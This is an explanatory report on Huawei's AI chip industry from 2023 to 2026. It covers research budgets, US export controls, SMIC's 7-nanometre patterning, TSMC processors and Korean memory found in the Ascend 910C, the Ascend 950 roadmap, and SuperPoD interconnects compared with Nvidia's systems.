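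The way Huawei organises its research makes its AI spending harder to estimate. In an article for Time in November 2026, Xu Zhijun, another of the rotating chairmen, described a central research organisation called the 2012 Laboratories. According to a Chinese translation, 观察者网's *华为轮值董事长罕见在美国《时代》杂志刊文* (2026), the company pays for some of the laboratories' work and the individual businesses pay for the rest. Ascend, 5G and automated-driving technology all began there at Huawei. Work on a chip design or a new material may end up in several products, so even Huawei might struggle to calculate an exact AI budget.

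Ren told People's Daily in June 2025 that Huawei was spending about 180 billion yuan a year on research, including about 60 billion on basic theory. He said the company set performance targets for the other 120 billion, which went to product development, but not for the basic research. The basic research figure may include some AI work, but it also covers other fields and excludes the engineering needed to turn a chip design into a product.

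Ericsson spent about US$5.2 billion on research in 2025 and Nokia about US$5.3 billion, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei FY2025*. Both concentrate on telecoms equipment, while Huawei's research spending also has to cover its other businesses.

Nvidia spent about US$18.5 billion on research in its financial year to January 2026, which overlaps almost entirely with Huawei's 2025. Huawei spent about 50% more, but nearly all of Nvidia's spending went into processors, the networks that connect them and the software that runs on them. To match Nvidia in dollars, Huawei would have had to devote two-thirds of its research budget to the same work, leaving US$9 billion for telecoms, phones, cars and everything else. If it had also spent as much on telecoms as Ericsson did, less than US$4 billion would have remained for its other businesses.

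Huawei therefore probably spends less than Nvidia on AI computing, although its total research budget is larger. It may get more research done per dollar than Nvidia, because engineers cost less in China. Huawei had about 114,000 research staff at the end of 2025, according to Zawya's *Huawei invests $27.5bln in R&D in 2025*. Its research budget works out at about US$240,000 per researcher, including equipment and materials as well as pay.

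## How Huawei got its AI chips made, 2023 to 2025

Huawei had the research budget to design chips, but after September 2020 it had no factory able to make its best ones. Yet by 2025 it was shipping hundreds of thousands of AI chips a year. Some contained processors that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, had learned to make with older machines. Many contained processors from TSMC, Huawei's former supplier, and most of the memory came from South Korea.

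### The controls of 2022 and 2024

The restrictions of 2019 and 2020 applied to Huawei and its affiliates. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department extended controls to China as a whole, in rules summarised in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Sellers needed a licence to supply any Chinese buyer with the most powerful AI chips, or to equip a Chinese factory that made advanced memory or processors at 16 or 14 nanometres and below. Officials would normally refuse a licence to equip such a factory if a Chinese company owned it.

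These nanometre figures name successive generations of chipmaking and no longer measure anything on the chip. A smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area. TSMC introduced its 7-nanometre process in 2018 and its 3-nanometre process in 2022.

The 2022 rules also required Americans to get a licence before helping such factories. Many American toolmakers abruptly stopped supporting their Chinese customers, according to Nikkei Asia's December 2024 investigation, *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess*.

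On 2 December 2024 the US Commerce Department added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the controls. The same package covered 24 more types of chipmaking machine and put 140 companies on the Entity List, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). The HBM rule applied to memory that moves more than two gigabytes a second per square millimetre, according to WorldECR (2024). That included HBM2, which was several years old by then, and everything newer. Sellers had until 31 December to comply with some of the new controls, and the delay greatly affected Huawei's memory supply.

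### The Mate 60 Pro and SMIC's 7-nanometre process

Huawei put the Mate 60 Pro phone on sale on 29 August 2023, while Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, was visiting China. It was the company's first flagship phone since 2020 to reach 5G speeds. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to identify their makers, found that SMIC had made the main processor with a 7-nanometre process. The phone also contained memory from SK Hynix of South Korea, which said it no longer did business with Huawei.

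SMIC had 7-nanometre technology before the October 2022 controls. Earlier that year, TechInsights had found a simpler 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a Bitcoin-mining machine. The Mate 60 Pro showed that SMIC could also make a complex processor in the quantities a popular phone requires.

It did so without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate onto a wafer, the silicon disc from which a factory cuts its chips. The narrowest spacing it can print is given by

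half-pitch = k × λ / NA

where the half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on how well the factory controls the process. The best machines SMIC can use have a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35. With k at 0.28, close to the practical limit, the half-pitch is 40 nanometres, so lines repeat every 80. The finest wires on a 7-nanometre chip repeat about every 40.

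EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can print such wires in one exposure. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. The first Trump administration pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling them to China, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026).

With the older machines, a factory has to build up the pattern in stages. It can print every second line, etch those lines into the wafer, and print the missing lines between them. Or it can coat the sides of each printed line with a thin film and remove the original line, which leaves two finer lines. Doing this twice leaves four. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips by repeated patterning, so SMIC was following a proven method.

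The method is slow and expensive. Every extra stage takes machine time and adds coating, etching and cleaning, and each new pattern has to line up with the last to within a few nanometres. A factory therefore finishes fewer wafers a month with the same machines, and more of its chips have defects. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis judge in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that an older ASML model still sold to China can make 7-nanometre chips, and probably more advanced ones, if the factory can ignore the cost or get a subsidy.

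SMIC has since taken the method further. James (2026) reports in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A but lags 38%* that the processor in a later Huawei phone has wires 32.5 nanometres apart in places. That is tighter than on Intel's 18A, one of the most advanced American processes, but SMIC still fits 38% fewer transistors into the same area.

### Why AI chips were harder than phone chips

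A single defect can ruin a chip, so large chips fail more often than small ones. If defects fall at random, the share of chips that work, called the yield, is roughly e^(−A × D), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area.

Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two processors of about 665 square millimetres each, according to Epoch AI. According to TrendForce, the Financial Times reported in early 2025 that Huawei's latest AI chips had a yield of nearly 40%, up from 20% a year earlier. By the formula above, a 40% yield at that size means about 0.14 defects per square centimetre. At that defect rate, about 87% of one-square-centimetre phone processors would work.

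A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 80 of the large processors or 640 of the small ones. At these yields, SMIC could get enough working large processors from one wafer for 16 Ascend 910Cs, or more than 550 working phone processors. These figures are rough because factories can sometimes use a faulty chip by switching off the defective part. The difference helps explain why, as Patel and colleagues note, SMIC gave only a small share of its advanced capacity to Ascend.

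### The processors TSMC made

In October 2024 TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, the 910C's predecessor, and found a processor made by TSMC. TSMC told the US government about a possible breach of export rules and said it had stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, according to DIGITIMES's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*.

Two people familiar with the US investigation told Reuters that the processor matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer (Claims Journal, 2025). Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, and in November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipments to China of AI chips made at 7 nanometres or better. The department added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

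Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC made nearly three million of these processors and that they probably ended up with Huawei. Patel and colleagues put the number at more than 2.9 million. TrendForce reported in March 2025 that sources had told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that the number was over two million. None of these figures comes from TSMC or Huawei, but even the lowest would be enough for a million 910Cs.

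TSMC's legal position was still uncertain in April 2025. It needed an American licence to make chips for Huawei, or certain advanced chips for anyone in China. Heim argued that TSMC should have refused the order, because the chip was designed for AI and the customer was based in China. Reuters' sources said the company might have to pay US$1 billion or more. The maximum fine is twice the value of the illegal sales, so a penalty of that size would imply sales of at least US$500 million. The Commerce Department had taken no public action against TSMC by then, and TSMC said it was cooperating and committed to obeying the law.

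The affair also led to a January 2025 rule that required chip manufacturers to examine orders for advanced chips more closely. The Trump administration soon said it would not enforce another regulation that the rule partly relied on. Alexandra Alper reported that in August 2026 the chairman of the House China committee was still urging the Commerce Department to enforce the manufacturers' rule.

The 910C joins two 910B processors in one package. TechInsights also found TSMC's processors in several samples of this chip, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). TSMC said they appeared to be the same processors TechInsights had examined in October 2024, and that it had since stopped making them. Huawei did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, which was made during a week-long Chinese holiday.

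A few samples cannot show what share of all 910Cs contained TSMC processors, because SMIC was making processors for the same chips. But the stock of TSMC processors was large compared with Huawei's output. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. Each 910B uses one processor and each 910C uses two, so Huawei needed about two million processors over the two years. If the figure of 2.9 million is right, TSMC's processors alone could have covered both years' shipments, even with substantial losses in assembly.

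They probably did not cover all of them, because the same analysts expected the stock to last until about mid-2026. Other estimates of Huawei's output are lower. The Financial Times reported 200,000 chips in 2024 and a plan for 400,000 in 2025, which would make Huawei's need for SMIC's processors even smaller.

### Memory from Samsung and SK Hynix

TechInsights also found foreign HBM in the 910C. One sample had Samsung memory and another had SK Hynix memory, both of an older type called HBM2E.

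Chinese buyers acquired a large stock of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the American export controls on it took effect. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them from Samsung. About seven million arrived in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline. At about eight stacks per chip, the total would be enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. These figures cover all of China, so Huawei may not have received every stack, but it was the country's largest maker of AI chips.

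The Commerce Department had allowed a similar delay in 2020, before TSMC's shipments to Huawei ended. Both delays spared suppliers a sudden loss and gave Chinese buyers time to stock up. SemiAnalysis campaigns openly for stricter controls, and its estimates support that position. But the foreign memory in TechInsights' samples is physical evidence and doesn't depend on a model.

Both Korean companies denied dealing with Huawei. SK Hynix told Bloomberg that it had ended all transactions with Huawei after the 2020 restrictions, and Samsung said it had no business relationship with the organisations the rules covered. Both statements can be true even though the companies' memory is in Huawei's chips, because a manufacturer may not know where its customers' purchases end up.

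Huawei had no Chinese supplier of HBM on the same scale. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's main maker of computer memory, had shipped very little of it by September 2025, and from 2026 the shortage was the main limit on Huawei's output.

### The factories and suppliers around Huawei

Huawei and the Chinese state had meanwhile begun building a domestic supply chain. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, told Bloomberg that Huawei had moved into chip production in 2022 with an estimated US$30 billion in government funding, according to eeNews Europe's *Huawei reportedly building secret fab network*. The money came from the central government and the city of Shenzhen. The association said Huawei had at least two factories and was building three more, all registered to other companies, Mobile World Live reported.

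The estimate is nearly 19 times the grants that Huawei declared for 2008 to 2018. If the money went to factories that Huawei does not legally own, it would not appear in Huawei's accounts. But the association's members include Intel, Samsung and TSMC, which compete with Chinese chipmakers, so later articles that merely repeat its figure are not enough to support it.

More is known about who owns the factories than about who funded them. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, identified companies linked to Huawei in Qingdao, Dongguan, Shenzhen and Fujian province, most of them state-owned or backed by local governments. It said there could be 20 sites in total, including research centres.

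In December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security named ten companies that it said posed "a significant risk of contributing" to Huawei's efforts to help China make advanced chips (*Additions and Modifications to the Entity List*, 2024). Officials need only reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to list a company, so the finding is a formal statement of suspicion and does not establish that Huawei owns or controls any of the ten. The table compares the finding with other reports about some of the main companies.

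| Company | Business | Among the ten? | Other reported links to Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiEn, Qingdao | Processors | Yes | Huawei engineers helped it develop newer processes (Nikkei Asia, unnamed sources) |
| SwaySure, Shenzhen | Memory | Yes | Huawei's support was important to its rapid progress (Nikkei Asia, unnamed sources) |
| SiCarrier, Shenzhen | Chipmaking machines | Yes | Huawei created it (Patel and colleagues) |
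| PXW, Shenzhen | Processors | No | A former Huawei executive runs it (eeNews Europe) |
| SJ Semiconductor, Jiangyin | Packaging | No | Huawei sent engineers to improve its packaging for AI chips (Nikkei Asia, unnamed sources) |

Nikkei Asia gives the most detailed account of how the network operates. Its sources said Huawei had hired hundreds of engineers who had worked at companies such as TSMC and Intel and sent them to its Chinese partners, where they attended technical meetings and helped solve production problems. By late 2024 SiEn was testing production at 14 nanometres. SJ Semiconductor could offer an alternative to TSMC's method of packaging AI chips, with about a tenth of TSMC's capacity. Huawei and the three partners did not respond to Nikkei Asia's questions.

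In this account, Huawei trains its suppliers, as Apple and Toyota do. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei also owns and runs some of the factories. They attribute US$7.3 billion of equipment purchases in 2024 to Huawei's network, up from almost nothing in 2022, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer of chipmaking machines. In July 2026, when reports again linked Huawei to memory factories run jointly with SwaySure, the company denied having a network of 11 factories behind state-owned companies, according to TechRadar's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026).

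Public money also went to companies that Huawei needs but that nobody seriously claims it owns. SemiAnalysis reports that the third round of China's national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, invested US$2 billion in CXMT. According to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025), the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the government was rationing SMIC's capacity to give Huawei's orders priority. If accurate, this is stronger evidence than any subsidy that Huawei is a national champion, because every wafer reserved for Huawei was unavailable to its Chinese competitors.

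### How Chinese the 2025 chips were

Huawei designed the 910C, but in the samples TechInsights examined, the memory was Korean and the processors were Taiwanese. TSMC made the processors with American technology, so American law applied to them. Amprazis's description of a supply chain wholly inside China was therefore untrue of Huawei's main AI chip as recently as 2025.

A 910C with SMIC processors relied less on foreign manufacturing, but SMIC still depended on foreign machines. Besides its ASML equipment, it received about US$126 million of machines in 56 illegal shipments from the American toolmaker Applied Materials, which agreed in February 2026 to pay a US$252 million penalty, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). A factory can keep using machines it already has, although it may struggle to get parts and repairs.

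Huawei's claims of self-reliance have mostly concerned phones. Richard Yu, who chairs its consumer business, said in 2024 that the company could source every component of its Mate 70 phones in China. In September 2026 Huawei said its newest phone processor contained no American-made components (Amir, 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*). Both claims may be accurate, but neither covers the machines that made the chips. Phones also do not need HBM, the part of an AI chip that Chinese companies found hardest to replace.

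Huawei had less choice about using Chinese parts once its stock of foreign ones began to run out. Epoch AI expects Huawei's next AI chip, the Ascend 950, to rely much more on SMIC. It thinks Huawei probably made the processors smaller because SMIC's yields on large ones were too low.

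## The Ascend 950 and the linking of thousands of chips, 2025 to 2026

In his People's Daily interview of June 2025, Ren accepted that a single Huawei chip lagged behind its American rivals, but argued that the company could make up the difference. He said Huawei used "cluster computing to compensate for single chips", mathematics to make up for physics, and other techniques to make up for Moore's law, the long-running trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years (translated in Schneider, 2025, *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research*). SMIC cannot make transistors as small as TSMC's, so Huawei has to look for gains in software, packaging and the links between chips.

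Ren first said that this approach gave results good enough for practical use. Later in the interview he said that stacking and clustering chips brought Huawei's computing up to the state of the art, a much bolder claim. Schneider noticed the inconsistency and suggested that Huawei had reason to understate its abilities, because the US government might then see less harm in relaxing its export controls.

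Huawei was still making the bolder claim in September 2026. According to a summary on the news site China Economic Net, Xu Zhijun told journalists that the company led the world in joining many chips into one computer, although Chinese manufacturing held back its individual chips.

### The chip roadmap to 2028

Xu had announced the chips for this strategy a year earlier in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech at Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai (Xu, 2025). He gave their speeds in two number formats. A chip can store each number in 16 bits (FP16), 8 bits (FP8) or 4 bits (FP4). Shorter numbers are less precise, but they need less memory and simpler circuits, so a chip can usually do twice as many operations a second each time the number of bits halves. One petaFLOPS (PFLOPS) is a million billion operations a second.

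| Chip | Release date announced in 2025 | FP8 speed | FP4 speed | Plans in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Early 2026 | 1 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | On sale in limited numbers |
| 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | In testing, with large-scale supply from the end of 2026 or early 2027 |
| 960 | Late 2027 | 2 PFLOPS | 4 PFLOPS | Two versions: 960DT in early 2027, 960PR in the third quarter |
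| 970 | Late 2028 | 4 PFLOPS | 8 PFLOPS | No change reported |

The new dates for the 960 put the training version three quarters ahead of the original plan, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that Huawei also named a chip for 2029 and admitted that it could not meet demand. Xu told the journalists that the 960's specifications had not changed.

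Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with each generation, although its manufacturing will barely improve. Epoch AI expects the 950 and 960 to use the same SMIC process, and the 970 to use one that fits only about 20% more transistors into the same area. Most of the fourfold gain between the 950 and the 970 therefore has to come from larger processors, or from more of them in each package. A 960 will probably need about twice as much silicon as a 950, and Huawei says it will have twice the memory. Customers will get a stronger chip sooner, but Huawei will not get much more computing power from each wafer. Huawei also plans to stack processors, but not in the Ascend line until 2030.

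### Two versions of the Ascend 950

The 950PR and 950DT contain the same processors but have different memory. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes, which it can read at 1.6 terabytes a second, while the 950DT has 144 gigabytes, which it can read at 4 terabytes a second. Huawei intends the 950PR mainly for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt. The 950DT is for training and for decode, the stage in which the model writes its answer.

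An example shows why these stages need different memory. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and stores each in one byte, for a total of 100 gigabytes. During prefill, the chip can process all the fragments of a prompt, called tokens, together. At two operations per parameter for each token, a 4,000-token prompt takes 800 trillion operations, or 0.8 seconds at 1 PFLOPS. The chip needs to read the parameters only once, which takes about 0.06 seconds on the 950PR and 0.025 on the 950DT, so faster memory would hardly speed up prefill.

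During decode, the model generates one token at a time and must read all its parameters again for each one. The arithmetic for a token takes 0.0002 seconds, but reading the parameters takes as long as before. The 950PR could therefore generate at most 16 tokens a second for one user, and the 950DT at most 40. Serving many users together lets them share each reading of the parameters, but the chip must also keep rereading a separate record of each user's conversation.

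With a larger supply, Huawei could have put fast memory in both versions. At the start of 2026, CXMT was still producing very little HBM, but plenty of LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type of memory common in phones. Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as a low-cost HBM of its own design. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, partly because in an image said to show the chip, the memory is too far from the processors to be HBM. If so, Huawei could make the 950PR without HBM and save its scarce supply for the 950DT.

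The processors are also smaller, at about 400 square millimetres each instead of 665. At the defect rate implied by the 910C's reported yield of 40%, about 57% of the smaller processors would work. A wafer fits roughly 140 of them instead of 80, so SMIC could get enough working processors from one wafer for about 40 Ascend 950s, compared with 16 910Cs. The real improvement may be smaller, because the 950 uses a newer process that could have more defects.

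### One chip compared with Nvidia's

The B300 in the table below belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. In 2026, Nvidia was already moving on to Blackwell's successor, Rubin.

| Measure | Huawei chip | Nvidia chip | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 arithmetic | 910C: 0.78 PFLOPS | H100: 0.99 PFLOPS | 1.3 times |
| FP8 arithmetic | 950DT: 1 PFLOPS | H100: 1.98 PFLOPS | 2 times |
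| FP4 arithmetic | 950DT: 2 PFLOPS | B300: 13.5 PFLOPS | 6.8 times |
| Memory speed | 950DT: 4 TB/s | B300: 8 TB/s | 2 times |

Ren's remark that Huawei was one generation behind was roughly right when he made it. Huawei's best chip in June 2025, the 910C, was close to the H100 in FP16, and Nvidia was by then one generation past the H100. By late 2026, the remark understated the gap. Epoch AI puts Huawei about four years behind on individual chips and expects Nvidia's lead in FP4 to reach 17.5 times in 2027.

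The 950DT compares best on memory speed. Epoch AI assumes a price of about US$20,000 for it and US$40,000 for Nvidia's B300, which would make memory speed per dollar the same for both chips. The B300 would still do more than three times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar. The 950DT could therefore be reasonable value for decode, although no reliable price is available and Nvidia's better software usually gets more out of its hardware.

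Whether the 950 is faster than the older 910C depends on the number format. Xu gave no FP16 speed for the 950 in his speech, but FP16 speed is usually half of FP8 speed, which would make it about 0.5 PFLOPS, compared with the 910C's 0.78. The 950 has about 40% less processor area, which leaves less room for arithmetic circuits. In FP8 the 950 reaches 1 PFLOPS, while the 910C has no circuits for that format and would have to convert the numbers to FP16. The 950 also handles FP4, which would be twice as fast as FP8.

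The 910C can, however, compute with 8-bit integers, a format called INT8. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Huawei's engineers ran a DeepSeek model on the chip in this format. The efficiency they reported implies a rated speed of about 1.5 PFLOPS, about 50% faster than the 950 in FP8. They found that the converted model was about as accurate as DeepSeek's own service on 16 tests. The 950's new formats therefore save developers from converting models, but do not always make it faster than the 910C.

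The 950PR also has only half the memory speed of the 910C. Each of the 910C's two processors can read its memory at 1.6 terabytes a second, according to *StrataCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for Huawei's systems. But if one wafer yields 40 of the new chips instead of 16 of the old, Huawei gets more computing power from the wafer in every format, even though some of the chips are slower. It then needs good links between the chips to make use of the larger number.

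### CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's rack

In March 2025, Huawei launched its first large SuperPoD, its name for many Ascend chips linked to work as one machine. It has up to 384 Ascend 910Cs, and Huawei's cloud business rents it out under the name CloudMatrix 384. Huawei had installed more than 300 by September 2025 and more than 1,000 a year later.

The system fills 16 cabinets, 12 for chips and four for network switches. Zuo and colleagues describe 48 units of eight Ascend chips each. Every unit has seven switches, each connected to 16 larger switches in the network cabinets. Each larger switch has 48 ports, one for every unit, so a message between any two units needs to pass through only one of them. The links leaving a unit can together carry as much data as the links inside it.

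Engineers call such a network non-blocking because all the chips can communicate at full speed at once, whichever chips they are sending to. Zuo and colleagues report that data transfer is less than 3% slower between chips in different units than between chips in the same unit, with an added delay of less than a millionth of a second. But 48 units use every port on the larger switches, so Huawei would need bigger switches or another layer of them to extend this design.

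Nvidia's equivalent is the NVL72, a single rack of 72 chips, which is also non-blocking. In the Blackwell version, each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second, more than twice the 400 of a CloudMatrix chip. Outside the rack, the speed falls to 100 gigabytes a second. Nvidia relies on software to keep the heaviest communication inside the rack, which is easier because each of its chips handles more of the computation.

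Huawei uses a set of communication rules called UnifiedBus to avoid that sudden drop. Most data centres use one set of rules inside a rack and another between racks, so the equipment has to convert data at the boundary. Liao Heng, HiSilicon's chief scientist, told journalists that conversion takes at least a microsecond on other systems, while UnifiedBus passes the data on in about 150 nanoseconds. Xu said UnifiedBus could carry up to 800 gigabytes a second between racks, compared with 200 for Nvidia. His figure for Nvidia is twice Epoch AI's because it includes traffic in both directions, and he did not say whether Huawei's figure does the same.

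Even with one set of rules, the CloudMatrix has a separate network for communication between SuperPoDs and a third that connects it to the rest of the data centre. Zuo and colleagues say Huawei kept these for compatibility with existing equipment and hopes to merge them later.

### Thousands of chips, at different distances

The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which Xu announced in September 2025 for release in late 2026, is more than 20 times as large. It holds up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs in 160 cabinets and covers 1,000 square metres. According to *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC* (Li, 2026), Huawei first showed it in public in July 2026 at an AI conference in Shanghai that Xi Jinping opened.

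Huawei arranges the chips in levels. Each cabinet has 64 chips, 16 cabinets form a group of 1,024, and a further layer of switches joins eight groups. Huawei could not make a non-blocking network for so many chips, or connect each chip directly to every other, which would take nearly 34 million links. An earlier Huawei paper, *UB-Mesh* (2025), describes the method. Chips have direct links to others in their own small group and also forward other chips' messages. When the shortest route is busy, a message can take a longer one.

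The distance between two chips therefore affects how quickly they can communicate. Neighbouring chips have a short route that no other chips use, while messages from one end of the SuperPoD to the other pass through links that many chips share.

| System | Chips | Most each chip can send | Can all chips send at full speed to any other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | Yes |
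| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | Yes |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | Yes |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1 TB/s | No |

Xu said that the Atlas 950 would have a total link speed of 16 petabytes a second, 62 times that of Nvidia's next system. That total is 8,192 chips multiplied by the 2 terabytes a second that each can send and receive. It does not measure the bisection bandwidth, which is the combined speed of the links between one half of a system and the other. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has published neither the bisection bandwidth nor the speed between individual pairs of chips. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell how much more slowly distant chips exchange data than nearby ones.

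*Many Processors, Still One Computer* (Liao, 2026), published under Huawei's name, defends the hierarchy. Liao accepts that communication slows with distance, but argues that AI training can allow for it. When several chips share one multiplication, they have to exchange results many times in each layer of the model, so they should be close together. Developers also train several copies of a model at once on different data. These copies need to combine their corrections only once per training step, so they can be in different halls. Liao concedes that some other kinds of computing do not divide up this way and should stay inside one SuperPoD.

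This argument is reasonable, and Google accepts it too. Google connects as many as 9,216 of its own AI chips in a network where the distance between chips also matters. But developers have to place each part of the work carefully. That depends on software, and Huawei's is weaker than Nvidia's.

Xu's comparison with Nvidia shows roughly how many chips the strategy requires. He said the Atlas 950 would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's next system, then called the NVL144, and 6.7 times the computing power. Nvidia was counting two processors in each chip, and has since renamed the system NVL72. Huawei therefore needs about 114 times as many chips, or 17 Ascend 950s to match the computing power of each Nvidia chip. On paper, seven Nvidia racks would match all 160 of Huawei's cabinets. The SuperPoD would have faster links between its cabinets than Nvidia has between its racks, but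 Huawei has not shown how much this improves performance.

In September 2026 Huawei announced a design called Peerium, which it says can make a million processors work as one computer. Huawei (2026) said that a cluster of 256,000 Ascend 950 cards was "currently being deployed and tested". Liao said that Chinese developers would need clusters of this size to train models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters within two years. The additional chips would mostly shorten training, because a full Atlas 950 already has enough memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a model of 40 trillion parameters would need 640 terabytes, and a full Atlas 950 has 1,152.

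It is less clear which systems customers were using. Huawei said in September that Ascend 950 SuperPoDs had entered commercial use, but Xu said that those with the 950DT were still in testing. The systems in use may contain the 950PR, which Huawei also offers in SuperPoD servers. They may also be smaller than the full design. Huawei had announced a maximum of 8,192 cards for the Atlas 950, but Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026) reported that Huawei's next system would raise the maximum from 1,024 cards to 4,096. The 1,024 figure matches the size of one of the eight groups in the full machine. Huawei's cloud business planned to rent out Ascend 950 clusters in China from 30 September and elsewhere from 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

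### A model split into experts

Large SuperPoDs should work particularly well for "mixture-of-experts" models, which consist partly of many small networks called experts. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Each expert layer routes the token to eight of 256 experts.

Zuo and colleagues put one expert on each processor. They used 320 processors, or 160 Ascend 910Cs, which left room for duplicates of busy experts and for the expert that every token uses. The processor handling a token sends it to the chosen experts, which do their calculations at the same time, and then combines their results. This exchange happens in dozens of layers for every token of the answer. DeepSeek used 144 Nvidia H800s for decode, with two of the 256 experts on each chip. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower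 links.

Spreading out the experts helps weak chips because each processor has fewer parameters to read for every token, and no expert has to wait for another on the same processor. But the chips have to communicate much more, which would be slow without good links.

In Huawei's tests, each 910C generated 1,943 tokens a second with no more than 50 milliseconds between a user's tokens. DeepSeek reported an average of 1,850 for each H800. When reading prompts of about 4,000 tokens, each 910C processed 6,688 tokens a second, compared with DeepSeek's 4,026 for each H800, excluding text already stored. The 910C has a lower rated speed than the H800, so these results support Ren's argument that good links can make up for weaker chips. Requiring faster responses greatly reduced the 910C's output, which fell to 538 tokens a second with a limit of 15 milliseconds between tokens.

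However, the tests came from Huawei and SiliconFlow, a company that worked with it, and used fixed-length prompts. DeepSeek's figures came from its service to real users, whose requests vary. The H800 was also an old chip by 2025. In tests by SemiAnalysis that Epoch AI cites, each chip in a newer Nvidia rack produced 1,920 or 9,228 tokens a second, depending on the software, with a shorter response time than Huawei's 50 milliseconds. The workloads may have differed, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the higher one is nearly five times Huawei's result.

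The results also come from the non-blocking CloudMatrix, so they don't show how well the Atlas 950's hierarchy works. Epoch AI thinks the larger system could suit models with many experts, because the individual messages are very small and the speed of any one link matters less. But according to Liao's paper, traffic between experts comes in bursts and depends on bisection bandwidth, one of the figures Huawei has not published. A model like DeepSeek-R1 could avoid the problem by running within one group of 1,024 chips, but it would gain little from the other seven groups.

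### The cost in power and reliability

Xu said in his 2025 speech that copper cables are fast only over short distances and can connect two cabinets at most. Larger systems need optical links, whose modules turn electrical signals into light and back. These modules use electricity and sometimes fail.

When Huawei introduced its next system, the Atlas 960E, it gave some indication of the hardware and power needed to link so many chips. This SuperPoD has 4,096 Ascend 960s and the same rated speed as a full Atlas 950. Connecting its chips in the usual way would take 48,000 optical modules, according to Huawei (2026), which replaced them with 5,500 new optical units. TechNode gave the number of modules as 40,000, but 48,000 better matches the new units' capacity. Huawei says the new units save more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip, so ordinary modules would have used at least that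 much just to move data.

The new units sit about five centimetres from the processor, which shortens the electrical part of the connection. Xu said that placing them even closer would cost much more, and that a failed unit could then ruin the whole chip. Xinhua described the Atlas 960E, which was still in testing in September 2026, as the first to use this technology, so Atlas 950 customers will not get the same saving.

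The number of parts makes failures routine. If each of 48,000 modules failed once in a hundred years, a system would still have more than one failure a day, and any of them could hold up a training run. Huawei's solution is to detect a broken optical path in about 100 nanoseconds and switch to another before the software detects the fault. Xu said in 2025 that such changes had made the optical links 100 times more reliable, but he did not give the failure rate.

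Huawei says the Atlas 960E will be available 99.8% of the time, or all but about 17 hours a year. A cluster of 256,000 cards would need 63 such systems. If they failed independently, all 63 would be working at once only about 88% of the time. Operators can reduce the effect by keeping spare machines and saving their progress often, but both take up computing power. Xu said that SuperPoDs make chips spend much more of their training time on useful work and that tests had confirmed this, but he gave no figures.

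Clustering also takes many chips and a lot of HBM, which Huawei cannot get enough of. Xu told the journalists that use of the 950DT for training would depend more on how many Huawei could supply than on how hard it promoted the chip.

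## Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's, 2026 to 2031

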